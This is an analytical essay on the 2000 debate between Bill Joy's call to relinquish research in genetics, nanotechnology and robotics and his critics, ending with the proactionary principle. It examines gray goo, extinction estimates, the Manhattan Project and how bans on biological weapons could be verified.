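# Relinquishment of dangerous technologies versus the proactionary principle

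## What were the dangerous technologies, and who was arguing about them?

In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy. *Why the future doesn't need us* proposed that humanity give up some research because it could end in human extinction. Joy called this relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Max More both published replies that year. In 2004 More proposed the proactionary principle, which makes innovation free by default and requires those who want to restrict it to justify doing so.

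Joy worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (including machine intelligence), which he abbreviated as GNR. He grouped them because he expected each to produce things that copy themselves. In 2000 the three fields were at very different stages. Genetic engineering was already a business, and Joy reported that the US Department of Agriculture had approved about fifty engineered crops for unlimited release. The kind of nanotechnology that alarmed him existed only as a design, and robots as intelligent as people were only a forecast.

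### Self-replication, assemblers and gray goo

Self-replication is the ability of an organism or device to make working copies of itself, as bacteria and computer viruses do. Because each copy can make another, one becomes two, two become four, and after thirty doublings there are more than a billion. Joy pointed out that a bomb goes off only once, while a single self-copying machine can become many. Doubling stops when materials or energy run out, so a replicator that needs a rare ingredient cannot spread far from its supply. The frightening case is a replicator that can live on whatever it finds outdoors. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew that runaway copying there at worst disables a machine or a network. He expected it to do far greater damage in the physical world.

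The nanotechnology in this debate goes back to a 1959 talk in which the physicist Richard Feynman imagined building things atom by atom. The engineer K. Eric Drexler turned that idea into a plan. According to *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, a history of the Foresight Institute's work published by the institute itself, which Drexler co-founded, he published a technical paper in 1981 that started from proteins, the molecular machines of living cells. Engineers would redesign proteins to hold reactive chemical groups in exact positions, then use them to build better molecular machines. After several generations, the machines would be able to assemble almost any three-dimensional molecular structure. Drexler took living cells as proof that molecular machinery can work. The field became known as molecular nanotechnology, which the Foresight Institute defines as the ability to program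 matter with molecular precision and scale the result up to products of any size.

In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler called the central machine an assembler, a microscopic device that would bond atoms into chosen patterns and so build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". He called an assembler that could also build copies of itself a replicator. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by the researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, quotes his account of how a replicator would work. Ordinary chemicals supply the materials and energy, and other tiny machines process them. A long polymer molecule with bumps along it carries the instructions, like a punched paper tape, and a reading device turns the pattern of bumps into movements of the assembler's arm. The tape holds the plans for another assembler, another reading device, the other machines and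 the tape itself, so one full run produces a second complete set. Drexler reckoned this would happen fast, because an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm could swing back and forth about fifty million times as often.

He expected such machines to bring great benefits, including medical devices that would operate inside single cells and goods as cheap as wood. He also warned that artificial "bacteria", tougher than real ones and able to live on almost anything, could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People in the field came to call this scenario gray goo. Joy explained that the name refers less to colour or texture than to the idea that a replicator able to wipe out life might be less interesting than a single species of crabgrass, because success at copying does not make a thing valuable.

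Nobody had built an assembler in 1986, or by the time Joy wrote. Drexler held that building one needed no new science, only an engineering effort comparable to the moon landing. Many scientists disagreed. In *The Ethics of Nanotechnology*, the philosopher George Khushf (2004) placed the whole project outside mainstream research and could name only one company, Zyvex, whose stated goal was to make assemblers. He also reported that the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley had accused Drexler of living in a pretend world where atoms go wherever a computer program sends them.

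Part of the confusion in the debate comes from the word "nanotechnology". By 2003 the US government was spending $774 million a year on it, but nearly all of that went to research unrelated to assemblers, on new materials, catalysts, drugs and electronics with parts between 1 and 100 nanometres in size. Carbon nanotubes are a typical product. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy distinguishes such materials from Drexler's idea because they do not let anyone manufacture large objects to a program. A reader in 2000 who heard that nanotechnology was booming could easily have taken the boom as evidence for what they then read about gray goo.

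Drexler and others concluded that swarms of free-moving replicators, the idea that had made him famous, were a poor way to manufacture anything, and he came to favour a sealed desktop device about the size of a microwave oven. The Foresight Institute concedes that by then gray goo had become a major obstacle to getting scientists to take the proposal seriously, because they did not want to promise miracles they could not see how to build or be blamed for dangers they considered impossible.

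### Robots that would replace people, or join them

The forecasts about robots came from two books, Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and Hans Moravec's *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. Both appeared in 1999, independently of each other, according to a later panel's announcement in the Foresight Institute's *Controversial spiritual robots debate now online*. Both men expected machines to overtake human intelligence during the twenty-first century, but they differed over what would then happen to humans.

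Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to succeed humans. In a passage that Joy quotes, he compared humanity with the marsupials of South America, most of which died out within a few thousand years once a land bridge let in better-adapted mammals from the north. He argued that in a wholly free market, robot-run industries would compete for matter, energy and space, raising prices until people could no longer afford to live. But markets are not wholly free, and he thought governments could tax the robot industries to keep humans in comfort, "perhaps for a long while". Joy took him to mean that humans would still die out eventually.

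Kurzweil expected humans to merge with machines. The mathematician William Dembski, a critic of Kurzweil's book, summarised its forecast in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2021): within about thirty years, people would scan their brains, load the result into computers and live there as programs, potentially for as long as there was hardware to run them. Those who declined would become something like pets. Max More found this future much more plausible than Moravec's, which he described in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) as an apartheid of human and machine. In Kurzweil's account, people would gradually augment themselves and would never face a separate race of machines.

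Kurzweil's dates rested on arithmetic, which Kurzweil (2001), in *The 21st Century*, went through for an audience of nanotechnology enthusiasts. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, which makes 100 trillion connections. If each performs some 200 calculations a second, the total is 20 million billion calculations a second. Computers would reach that figure by around 2020, he said, and by 2050 a thousand dollars' worth of computing would equal all human brains together. He added that the pace of technical progress was itself doubling every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. (The sum works if one counts each decade at the pace it reaches by its end: ten years times 2, plus ten times 4, and so on up to ten times 1,024.)

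Joy's estimate was a little more cautious and came from his experience designing processors. He thought that by 2030 engineers could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, a doubling every eighteen months. Both estimates cover only raw computing capacity, not how to write the software. For that, Kurzweil relied on scientists learning to copy the brain's methods, as some had begun to do with hearing. Joy admitted that in all his work on software and chips he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine.

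### A hotel bar at Lake Tahoe

Joy was an unlikely person to warn about technology. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s, he wrote the text editor vi and much of Berkeley Unix, a widely used version of the Unix operating system. He then co-founded Sun Microsystems, where he worked on processors and on the Java and Jini software. The reporter John Markoff (2000), who broke the news of the essay on 13 March, added that Joy had co-chaired a presidential commission on the future of information technology. Markoff observed that such warnings had typically come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream.

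He also already knew about the dangers of nanotechnology. He had read and enjoyed *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, and in October 1989 he told the audience at the Foresight Institute's first research conference that they could not simply do their science and ignore the ethics. Physicists then persuaded him that the technology might never work, or at least not soon, and he went back to software.

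A conversation in the autumn of 1998 unsettled Joy. He and Kurzweil, then known for inventing the first reading machine for the blind, were both speaking at Telecosm, a technology conference that the writer George Gilder held at Lake Tahoe. Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over and resumed a discussion with Searle from their panel, which Joy had missed. Kurzweil said that technology would accelerate and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of such ideas as science fiction, but now an inventor whose record he respected was presenting them as a near-term prospect.

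Kurzweil gave Joy part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and reading it made Joy more uneasy. He thought Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome, though Kurzweil had deliberately included dark scenarios in the book. On a panel printed in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil recalled that critics had faulted his first book for paying too little attention to the dangers of technology, and that he had decided to make up for it. Joy began trying out passages on friends, and flew to Los Angeles to ask one of them, the supercomputer designer Danny Hillis, about merging with machines. Over dinner, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

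Then, in the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told Joy that electronics made of single molecules had become practical. Joy took this as a sign that assemblers might arrive within twenty years, so he returned to the subject after ten years away from it. He reread Drexler's chapters on danger and was dismayed at how little of them he had remembered. He was inferring a lot from Hasslacher's news, because a molecular switch is only a component, while an assembler has to manufacture things.

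Accounts of the evening in the bar differ slightly. More, who was not there, placed Moravec at the table instead of Searle. Kurzweil later recalled that the *Wired* essay appeared about eight months after the conversation, but the gap was closer to eighteen months.

### The order of the texts

The first of the documents came before Joy's essay. From 19 to 21 February 1999, the Foresight Institute and its sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft voluntary safety rules for molecular nanotechnology. Drexler and Christine Peterson, who had founded the Foresight Institute together in 1986, took part, as did Merkle. So the people closest to the technology were already working on its risks when Joy published his essay, and More later used this to criticise Joy.

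Joy's essay appeared in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. On 1 April he sat on a panel at Stanford University with Kurzweil, Moravec and Merkle, at a symposium that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had organised under the title *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*

More replied on 7 May. He had helped to start the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and the Extropy Institute grew out of it. The institute was a centre of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. More called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling", and complained that Joy had read almost nothing by the people who had spent years on these questions. The Foresight Institute was friendlier. It invited Joy to discuss its draft guidelines that month, and he proposed, among other things, that developers be required to carry insurance. The institute released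 the first public version of the guidelines on 14 June 2000.

Kurzweil replied on 23 October 2000 in *Promise and Peril*. He rejected the idea of giving up whole fields but accepted much of Joy's diagnosis, and took some credit for alerting Joy to the dangers. He wrote that in public debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. At Harvard that autumn, a Nobel laureate had told the two of them that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years off and so no cause for concern. Kurzweil thought the estimate was reasonable at the current rate of progress, but wrong because that rate was rising. The British technology site The Register, in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, was just as doubtful about a robotic world. Many scientists did not accept that these machines were coming. Joy, Kurzweil and More all did, but they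 disagreed about what to do about it.

The proactionary principle came nearly four years later. On 14 February 2004 the Extropy Institute announced an online gathering, the Vital Progress Summit. Its *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004) promised a "ProActionary Statement" opposing both *Beyond Therapy*, a report by President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, and the use of the precautionary principle to turn people against biotechnology. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective measures before anyone has scientifically established a suspected harm. More wrote up the result in *The Proactionary Principle* and credited the summit's discussions for much of it. Joy's essay did not prompt the summit, but largely the same people were involved, including Kurzweil and Peterson as keynote participants.

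## Why did Bill Joy want some research given up?

Joy spread his argument through a long, personal essay that also covers his schooldays, his career in software and his grandmother's distrust of antibiotics. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics will produce things that copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could grow out of control.
2. People who misuse these technologies will need knowledge, but no rare materials or large facilities.
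3. Individuals and small groups will therefore be able to do harm on a scale that used to take a state.
4. Companies are developing the technologies for profit and in competition, and will not stop of their own accord.
5. Defensive shields would either fail or be as dangerous as the threat itself.
6. Escaping into space would not solve the problem.
7. That leaves relinquishment, which Joy called the "only realistic alternative".

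Joy argued by elimination, so his argument is only as strong as his list of alternatives. He gave shields and space a few paragraphs each and discussed the law in a footnote, which cites a paper by David Forrest on strict liability. Under strict liability, developers must pay for any harm they cause, whether or not they were at fault. No developer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere, so in theory nobody should develop nanotechnology. Joy concluded that this left only government regulation, which he called "not a comforting thought". He did not explain why, although relinquishment would also need governments to enforce it.

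### Mass destruction from knowledge alone

Joy compared the new technologies with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. To build a nuclear weapon, a state needed closely guarded information and raw materials that almost nobody could obtain. Biological and chemical weapons programmes also tended to be large. Joy expected these obstacles to disappear, so that anyone with the right knowledge could use the new technologies as weapons. He called this danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and thought self-replication would make it far worse.

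Joy took his model for the attacker from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a plague he has made. Joy remarked that people were lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people over seventeen years, was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Kurzweil shared this fear, and wrote that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon have the means to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb.

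Of Joy's three fields, genetics best fits the idea that the danger comes from a small group with a grudge. Assemblers would fit it too if anyone knew how to make one. Intelligent robots hardly fit it, because Joy, following Moravec, feared that a whole industry of machines would crowd people out, which could happen without any such group.

A disaster could also kill almost everyone without causing extinction. The philosopher John Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, recalled that when the disease myxomatosis first reached Australia, it killed all but two in every thousand infected rabbits. If an equally deadly disease had infected all 5.7 billion people alive in 1996, more than eleven million would have survived. Joy knew that many terrible outcomes fall short of extinction, and complained that the usual estimates leave them out. Such outcomes might justify giving up some research even if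 extinction were impossible. But one would then have to weigh the benefits of the research against a harm that is very large rather than infinite.

### Could anyone build these things?

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, was among the doubters. In *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000), he wrote that chips do not get smarter by getting faster, any more than people get brighter by moving their arms faster. He saw no technology on the research horizon that would make computers intelligent in the normal sense, and proposed waiting to see whether the dangers had any basis beyond imagination.

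Dertouzos also doubted that anyone could judge a technology in advance. In 1963 he and his colleagues built time-shared computers to spread the cost of a $2 million processor among many users. A few years later the US defence research agency DARPA built the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet, so that its contractors would share machines instead of buying more. Both projects instead succeeded because they let people share information. He added that people still cannot say whether cars have been good for society on balance, so they can hardly decide which unbuilt technologies to forgo.

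If we cannot foresee what a technology will do, we also cannot foresee that it will be safe. Waiting for evidence is reasonable only if the evidence arrives before the damage, and Joy doubted that it would in the case of replicators.

Kurzweil and Dertouzos then debated the matter in the same magazine, in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. Kurzweil again took Joy's side on feasibility. He wrote that people can see the danger in every college biotechnology laboratory being able to make self-replicating pathogens without foreseeing every use of the technology. Machines can be dangerous well below human intelligence, and computer viruses copy themselves with very little intelligence. He also reported a consensus in the nanotechnology community that self-replication would be feasible in the 2020s, if not sooner. That consensus is weak evidence because the people who shared it already believed in the project.

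Kurzweil also gave an example of machines getting smarter. He had recently talked to a German speaker through software that translated his speech as he spoke. Dertouzos replied that his own laboratory was full of systems that understood speech on narrow subjects such as the weather or airline bookings, but he did not call that intelligence. He now said, though, that nobody had any basis for asserting either that machine intelligence would come or that it would not. This was more careful than his column, and it weakened his case against Joy because Joy was asking how to prepare for something that might happen.

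Dertouzos also argued that the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology matches the ratio of good to evil people, which stays fairly constant through the ages. Even if that is true, it does not address Joy's fear that each evil person would soon be able to do far more damage.

In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, accused futurologists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. Brown and Duguid knew the nanotechnology case at first hand, because Drexler and Merkle had worked with them at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Drexler and Merkle had built design software there and run simulations, which Brown and Duguid believed proved that molecular devices were possible in theory. But nobody had laid out a detailed route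 from the simulations to a working system.

Joy had made a similar jump with biology. He cited an article by the biologist Stuart Kauffman about a short chain of 32 amino acids that can speed up its own production, and took it as a hint that self-replication might be more fundamental, and so harder to control, than people thought. Brown and Duguid (2001) pointed out in *Don't Count Society Out* that Kauffman did not know whether the finding was seminal or a mere curiosity. They were just as doubtful about robots, and thought computer science was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's language, learning or common sense. Today's chatbots have made that view outdated, at least on language. At a robotics conference at MIT in 2000, experts collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five.

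Brown and Duguid's best point was that replicators depend on their surroundings. A tropical seaweed that escaped through aquarium outlet pipes spread over the sea floor off France and California because it found a suitable habitat and no predators. A virus that kills too efficiently destroys the hosts it needs. Artificial replicators, they argued, would start out weak and dependent on special surroundings provided by their makers, so people could control them by controlling those surroundings. They quoted Merkle, who believed in nanotechnology, on how hard it is to design a machine that copies itself even under controlled conditions, let alone one as adaptable as a living thing.

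The engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel, another believer, said much the same in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (2000). He had spent months depressed about gray goo after reading Drexler, but he reported that people in the field soon found gray goo harder to design than they had imagined. The mathematician John von Neumann had described a self-replicating machine half a century earlier, and nobody had yet built one.

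After a career spent trying to make software reliable, Joy believed that people overestimate their ability to design things. His critics took the clumsiness of existing machines as evidence that dangerous ones were a long way off. Joy concluded from it that powerful machines, when they did come, would probably not work as their designers intended, which could be true even if his critics were right about the timing.

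The objections are strong against runaway assemblers and fairly strong, for 2000, against a robot species. They are much weaker against engineered germs, because bacteria and viruses already copy themselves. Without the parts his critics found unrealistic, Joy's argument is therefore mostly about biology. Brown and Duguid conceded that self-replication was most evident in bioengineering, though they thought mishaps there would probably not endanger humanity's existence.

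### How likely was extinction?

Joy supported his warning with two estimates, neither of which comes from data. He wrote that Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and that Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through".

Joy left out Leslie's time span and turned a hopeful remark into a warning. *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a 1996 Times Higher Education review of Leslie's book *The End of the World*, quotes the passage, in which Leslie "feels inclined to say" that the chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries is perhaps as high as 70 percent. The reviewer, the Stanford engineer Ronald Bracewell, complained that Leslie had catalogued the dangers in detail but declined to combine their probabilities by standard actuarial methods.

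Leslie's catalogue also covered much more than Joy's subject, including nuclear war, damage to the ozone layer, asteroids and people's unwillingness to rear children. Leslie listed nanotechnology, but he wrote in his article that gray goo was probably two or three centuries away. Giving up research in Joy's three fields would therefore have removed only part of Leslie's 30 percent, and nobody had worked out how much.

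Much of the estimate came from the doomsday argument, an abstract line of reasoning that the cosmologist Brandon Carter had devised. According to Leslie, the population has grown so fast that about one in ten of all the people who have ever lived is alive now. If humanity dies out soon, people alive today will have had an ordinary place in human history. If it lasts for many more centuries or colonises the galaxy, perhaps only one human in 10,000 will have lived at this time. Leslie argued that it would be surprising to find oneself in so small a group, so our living now is some evidence that humanity will die out soon.

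Leslie said that the argument had moved him from a "guesstimate" of 5 percent to 40 percent. This raised the odds from 1:19 to 2:3, or about thirteenfold. His own example, one in ten against one in 10,000, would multiply the odds by a thousand and give a risk of about 98 percent. He must therefore have discounted the argument heavily, and how much to discount it was a matter of judgement. Joy's footnote suggests that the argument would raise the risk well above 30 percent, but in Leslie's article the risk without it was only 5 percent.

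Later researchers have criticised this method. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates of catastrophic risks and graded the methods behind them. They rated the doomsday argument and similar arguments high for ease of use but very low for rigour, handling of uncertainty and usefulness. They thought such arguments could still help set a starting estimate, which matters more than usual when there is hardly any evidence to correct it.

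Kurzweil's figure was an opinion, which he offered with the remark that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

Joy might have replied that the exact numbers do not matter, since he asked for great caution even if extinction was merely possible. But that standard rules out too much. Leslie also mentioned that a future particle accelerator might create a bubble that destroys the galaxy, so under Joy's standard physicists would have to stop building accelerators too.

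### Profit, momentum and the atomic bomb

Governments ran the weapons programmes of the twentieth century, mostly in their own laboratories. Joy pointed out that corporations were developing almost all of the new technologies, that the products had ordinary commercial uses, and that there was no profit in publicising the dangers. He expected a series of small, sensible advances to add up to something very dangerous, without anyone involved being wicked or intending that result.

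Brown and Duguid replied that markets can also stop technologies. Genetically modified food looked unstoppable in the late 1990s until consumers boycotted it, farmers uprooted crops, and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Aventis CropScience earned less than $1 million by licensing StarLink, an engineered maize, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the maize turned up in other people's grain. Joy had underrated these pressures. But they work on companies that need customers, and a small group making a weapon doesn't need any.

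Joy used the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, as an example of what happens when nobody calls a halt. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led its scientists, had feared that Hitler might get such a weapon. Shortly after Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of the physicists felt that perhaps the work should stop. Oppenheimer argued for continuing, saying that the United Nations, soon to be founded, ought to know about atomic weapons. Joy found this reason a bit strange. He thought it more likely that the work went on because the project had built up momentum, with its first test, Trinity, so close.

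The scientists also went ahead despite dangers they knew about. A calculation by the physicist Edward Teller had led them to fear that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and a revised calculation lowered the estimated chance of destroying the world to three in a million. Oppenheimer was still worried enough to arrange for a possible evacuation of part of New Mexico. Within a month of the test, two bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Joy quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's explanation that "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no".

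After the war, Oppenheimer worked on a report proposing that states hand over their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. Joy counts this proposal as a form of relinquishment. The report led to a plan that the United States submitted to the United Nations in June 1946, but the UN never adopted it. The Soviet Union exploded its own atomic bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs. Joy concluded that people have to agree on restraint before a race begins, because races are very hard to end. He also feared that the next breakthrough would come with less warning. The Trinity test was a large and difficult last step that everyone involved could see coming, whereas uncontrolled self-replication might arrive as suddenly as the news that scientists had cloned a mammal.

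Joy's view that momentum kept the atomic bomb project going in 1945 is open to doubt. Germany had surrendered, but the United States was still at war with Japan, and Joy accepts that President Truman badly wanted to end that war without an invasion. That was reason enough to finish a bomb, even without momentum. The years after 1945 are better evidence for the danger of an arms race, but distrust between two governments largely caused that race. Joy thought the situation in 2000 was different because no enemy was threatening civilisation, and habit, desire and economic competition were driving research instead. If so, the Manhattan Project is a less exact precedent than he made it out to be.

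Brown and Duguid drew a more hopeful lesson from the nuclear age. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer promised Americans cars that would run on a uranium plant the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974, experts predicted that the United States would have 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but protesters, regulators, accidents and costs got in the way, and the country ended up with about 100. This is good evidence that society can slow a technology down, but it concerns only power stations, and the same society did not stop the hydrogen bomb.

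### Shields and computer viruses

Drexler had proposed defending against dangerous replicators with a nanotechnological shield, an immune system for the biosphere that would hunt down any replicators that escaped or were released on purpose. Joy thought the shield would itself be extremely dangerous, because nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He also recalled the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had heard some of the discussions about it, thought that local defences might let only a few percent of missiles through, at vast expense, but that a shield over the whole country was nonsense.

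Self-replication changes this arithmetic. If a defence destroyed 99 percent of a swarm in one strike and then stopped, the survivors would need fewer than seven doublings to make up the loss. But a defence that keeps working can shrink the swarm without being perfect, as long as it destroys more than half of the copies each time they double. The outcome therefore depends on whether defenders can keep pace, which a comparison with missiles does not show.

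Joy then extended his conclusion to genetics and robotics in a couple of sentences. He wrote that all these technologies were too powerful to shield against in the time available, and that the side effects of developing shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. This is hard to accept for disease, because vaccines, antibiotics and sanitation are shields, and nobody would call their side effects as dangerous as the plagues. Defence may still fail against a new disease that spreads faster than doctors can respond. That would be a reason to speed up the response, an option Joy did not discuss.

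Kurzweil offered computer viruses as a test case. They were a wholly artificial kind of replicator, unknown a few decades earlier, and when they appeared, people feared that more sophisticated ones might destroy the networks they spread through. That did not happen, because programmers developed defences as the viruses developed. Kurzweil put the damage at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit people get from computers and networks. He showed no calculation, and nobody had the estimate of computers' total value to the world that he would have needed to make one.

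He anticipated the objection that computer viruses do not kill people, and argued that it strengthened his case. Because the viruses are seldom deadly, more people are willing to write and release them, and everyone else is fairly relaxed about the problem. He wrote that the response to something that could kill on a large scale would be "vastly more intense".

This is persuasive about bored students and careless programmers, but much less so about the people Joy had in mind, who would choose a weapon because it was deadly. People who defend computers also have advantages that doctors lack. Brown and Duguid, who sided with Kurzweil on this question, noted that a user can disconnect from the network or switch the machine off. People can also restore a ruined computer from a backup, and programmers learned to fight viruses by living through many infections. With a replicator that could kill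 millions the first time, there might be no chance to learn. Joy's argument was about the worst single case, and an average cost of a tenth of one percent is a poor guide to that.

The comparison does show that self-replication alone need not lead to disaster. Part of the reason, Brown and Duguid explained, is that the connections that let a virus spread also let the cure spread and help investigators trace where the virus came from. The "I love you" virus travelled around the world from a student's computer in Manila by persuading people to open a message, so people could also slow such viruses by changing their habits.

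Joy himself later sounded a little closer to this view. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the SARS epidemic, he told Wired in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* that he stood by everything he had written except the title, which the magazine had chosen. But he also said that since the technologies would not stop on their own, people should do what they could "to give the good guys a head start", which assumes that defence can work.

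### Leaving Earth, or closing the box

Some people had suggested to Joy that humanity should spread through the galaxy as quickly as possible, so that no single disaster could end it. He asked who would take responsibility for the majority left behind, and whether the emigrants might take the danger with them. The plan he described gives reason to think they would, because it relies on von Neumann probes, machines that copy themselves as they travel from star to star. People would have to build these probes before leaving, and self-replicating machines are one of the dangers they would be trying to escape.

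That left relinquishment, so Joy proposed to protect humanity by limiting knowledge. This was hard to reconcile with his own statement that "Ideas can't be put back in a box," because, unlike uranium or plutonium, they don't need to be mined or refined, and anyone can copy them freely.

The two statements are consistent if the dangerous knowledge does not exist yet. Joy wrote of limiting the "pursuit" of certain knowledge and described the boxes as "almost open", so he seems to have meant that people should stop before making the discoveries. This made sense for assemblers in 2000, since nobody knew how to build one, but assemblers were the danger that critics had the best reasons to doubt. The danger was most credible in genetics, where it was too late to prevent the discovery of techniques that, as Joy noted, were already on sale.

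An agreement to give up research is also fragile because research results are easy to copy. If 99 laboratories give up a line of research and the hundredth publishes its results, everyone has them. Joy recognised that relinquishment would need inspection on an unprecedented scale, and he wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath.

Joy took hope from the United States' decision to give up developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. In his account, the Americans realised that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but others could easily copy them, so the country would be safer if it never finished the work. He applied the same reasoning to genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. However, the United States had given up only a class of weapons, and biologists remained free to study the microbes.

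## How was relinquishment to be verified, and what would the scientists' oath add?

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping to it. Joy thought verifying relinquishment would be difficult but possible. He wanted a system of inspection like the one for biological weapons, but "on an unprecedented scale", because private companies worldwide were developing the new technologies. Inspectors would check computers and networks as well as buildings. Companies would have to open their work to outsiders, which he hoped new forms of intellectual property protection would make acceptable. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle when necessary, "even at high personal cost".

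Joy left most of the verification system's design open, including who would employ the inspectors, what they could demand to see, and what would happen to a country that turned them away. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom, and his critics argued that it would amount to authoritarian control. Protecting intellectual property is also harder than he made it sound. A patented invention is already public, so a company loses little by showing it to an inspector. But a trade secret is valuable only while outsiders do not know it, and if companies may withhold information to protect their secrets, they could use the same right to hide violations.

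Joy proposed to verify relinquishment across whole industries, using the inspection of biological weapons as his model. But in April 2000 there was no inspection system for biological weapons. Diplomats in Geneva had been trying to agree on one since 1995.

### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

Joy's one general rule was that verification is as hard as telling forbidden activities from legitimate ones. A ban on nuclear tests is easy to verify because a test shakes the ground and can release radioactivity, both of which other countries can measure, and because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to set off a nuclear explosion.

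A vaccine laboratory is much harder to verify. Its staff grow dangerous microbes and study how they cause disease, and people making a weapon might do the same. The difference is mainly the purpose of the work, which an inspector cannot see by looking at the equipment. The central rule of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, so an inspector would have to judge whether a justification was good enough.

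Inspectors may see no sign of forbidden work at a software firm, because a forbidden program runs on the same computers as a permitted one and looks much like it until somebody reads and understands the code. An employee could also copy the program elsewhere and delete the original before the inspection began. Inspectors would need to read the source code, which is often the firm's most valuable secret.

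The rule leaves out the number of places to inspect. Suppose a country has 10,000 biological laboratories, one of them is breaking the agreement, and inspectors wrongly suspect one in every hundred innocent laboratories. They will then have about a hundred false alarms to investigate along with the real violation. The rule also leaves out how much a single failure matters. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching any given secret programme, most governments would hesitate to start one. But if ten programmes start anyway, the chance of catching all ten is only about 35 percent. That might be good enough for ordinary weapons, but not for a replicator that can destroy the biosphere, the danger that led Joy to propose relinquishment.

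### The American renunciation of 1969

Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment was the American decision to give up biological weapons. He took his account from a talk by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged the government to end its programme. In *The Problem of Biological Weapons*, Meselson (1999) wrote that the United States had spent nearly thirty years on these weapons. By the end of the Second World War, the main research centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland had about 250 buildings and 3,400 employees.

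Soon after taking office, President Nixon ordered the first review in fifteen years of the country's biological weapons. Officials concluded that the weapons worked but offered little gain, because the United States was already one of the few powers able to destroy on that scale. They also saw the risk that Joy stressed, that others would copy the weapons. In November 1969 Nixon gave up the weapons, and three months later he gave up toxins as well. The government destroyed its stocks and dismantled the production plants or converted them to peaceful uses.

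This shows that a government can give up a dangerous technology out of self-interest, without any inspection, when it has little use for the technology and fears that others will copy it. Joy's technologies meet only the second condition. Joy himself wrote that genetic engineering might soon treat or cure most diseases, so a country that relinquished it would lose a great deal.

Nixon also gave up less knowledge than Joy's use of the example suggests. His order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (published by the U.S. State Department), confined the American programme to defence but still allowed research into the offensive side of biological agents where the military needed it to plan defences. So even the model case of relinquishment left scientists doing work that an outsider would have struggled to tell from the forbidden kind.

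Such work carries its own risk. In autumn 2001, someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The Justice Department concluded years later that the sender was a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, who had died before he could stand trial. If that is right, the attack came from a laboratory that the renunciation had deliberately left open.

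### The Soviet programme

Nixon also backed a British proposal for what became the Biological Weapons Convention, the first worldwide treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. It came into force in 1975. Meselson pointed out that it had no organisation, budget, inspections or sanctions. Its members promised only that they would never develop, produce or keep such weapons.

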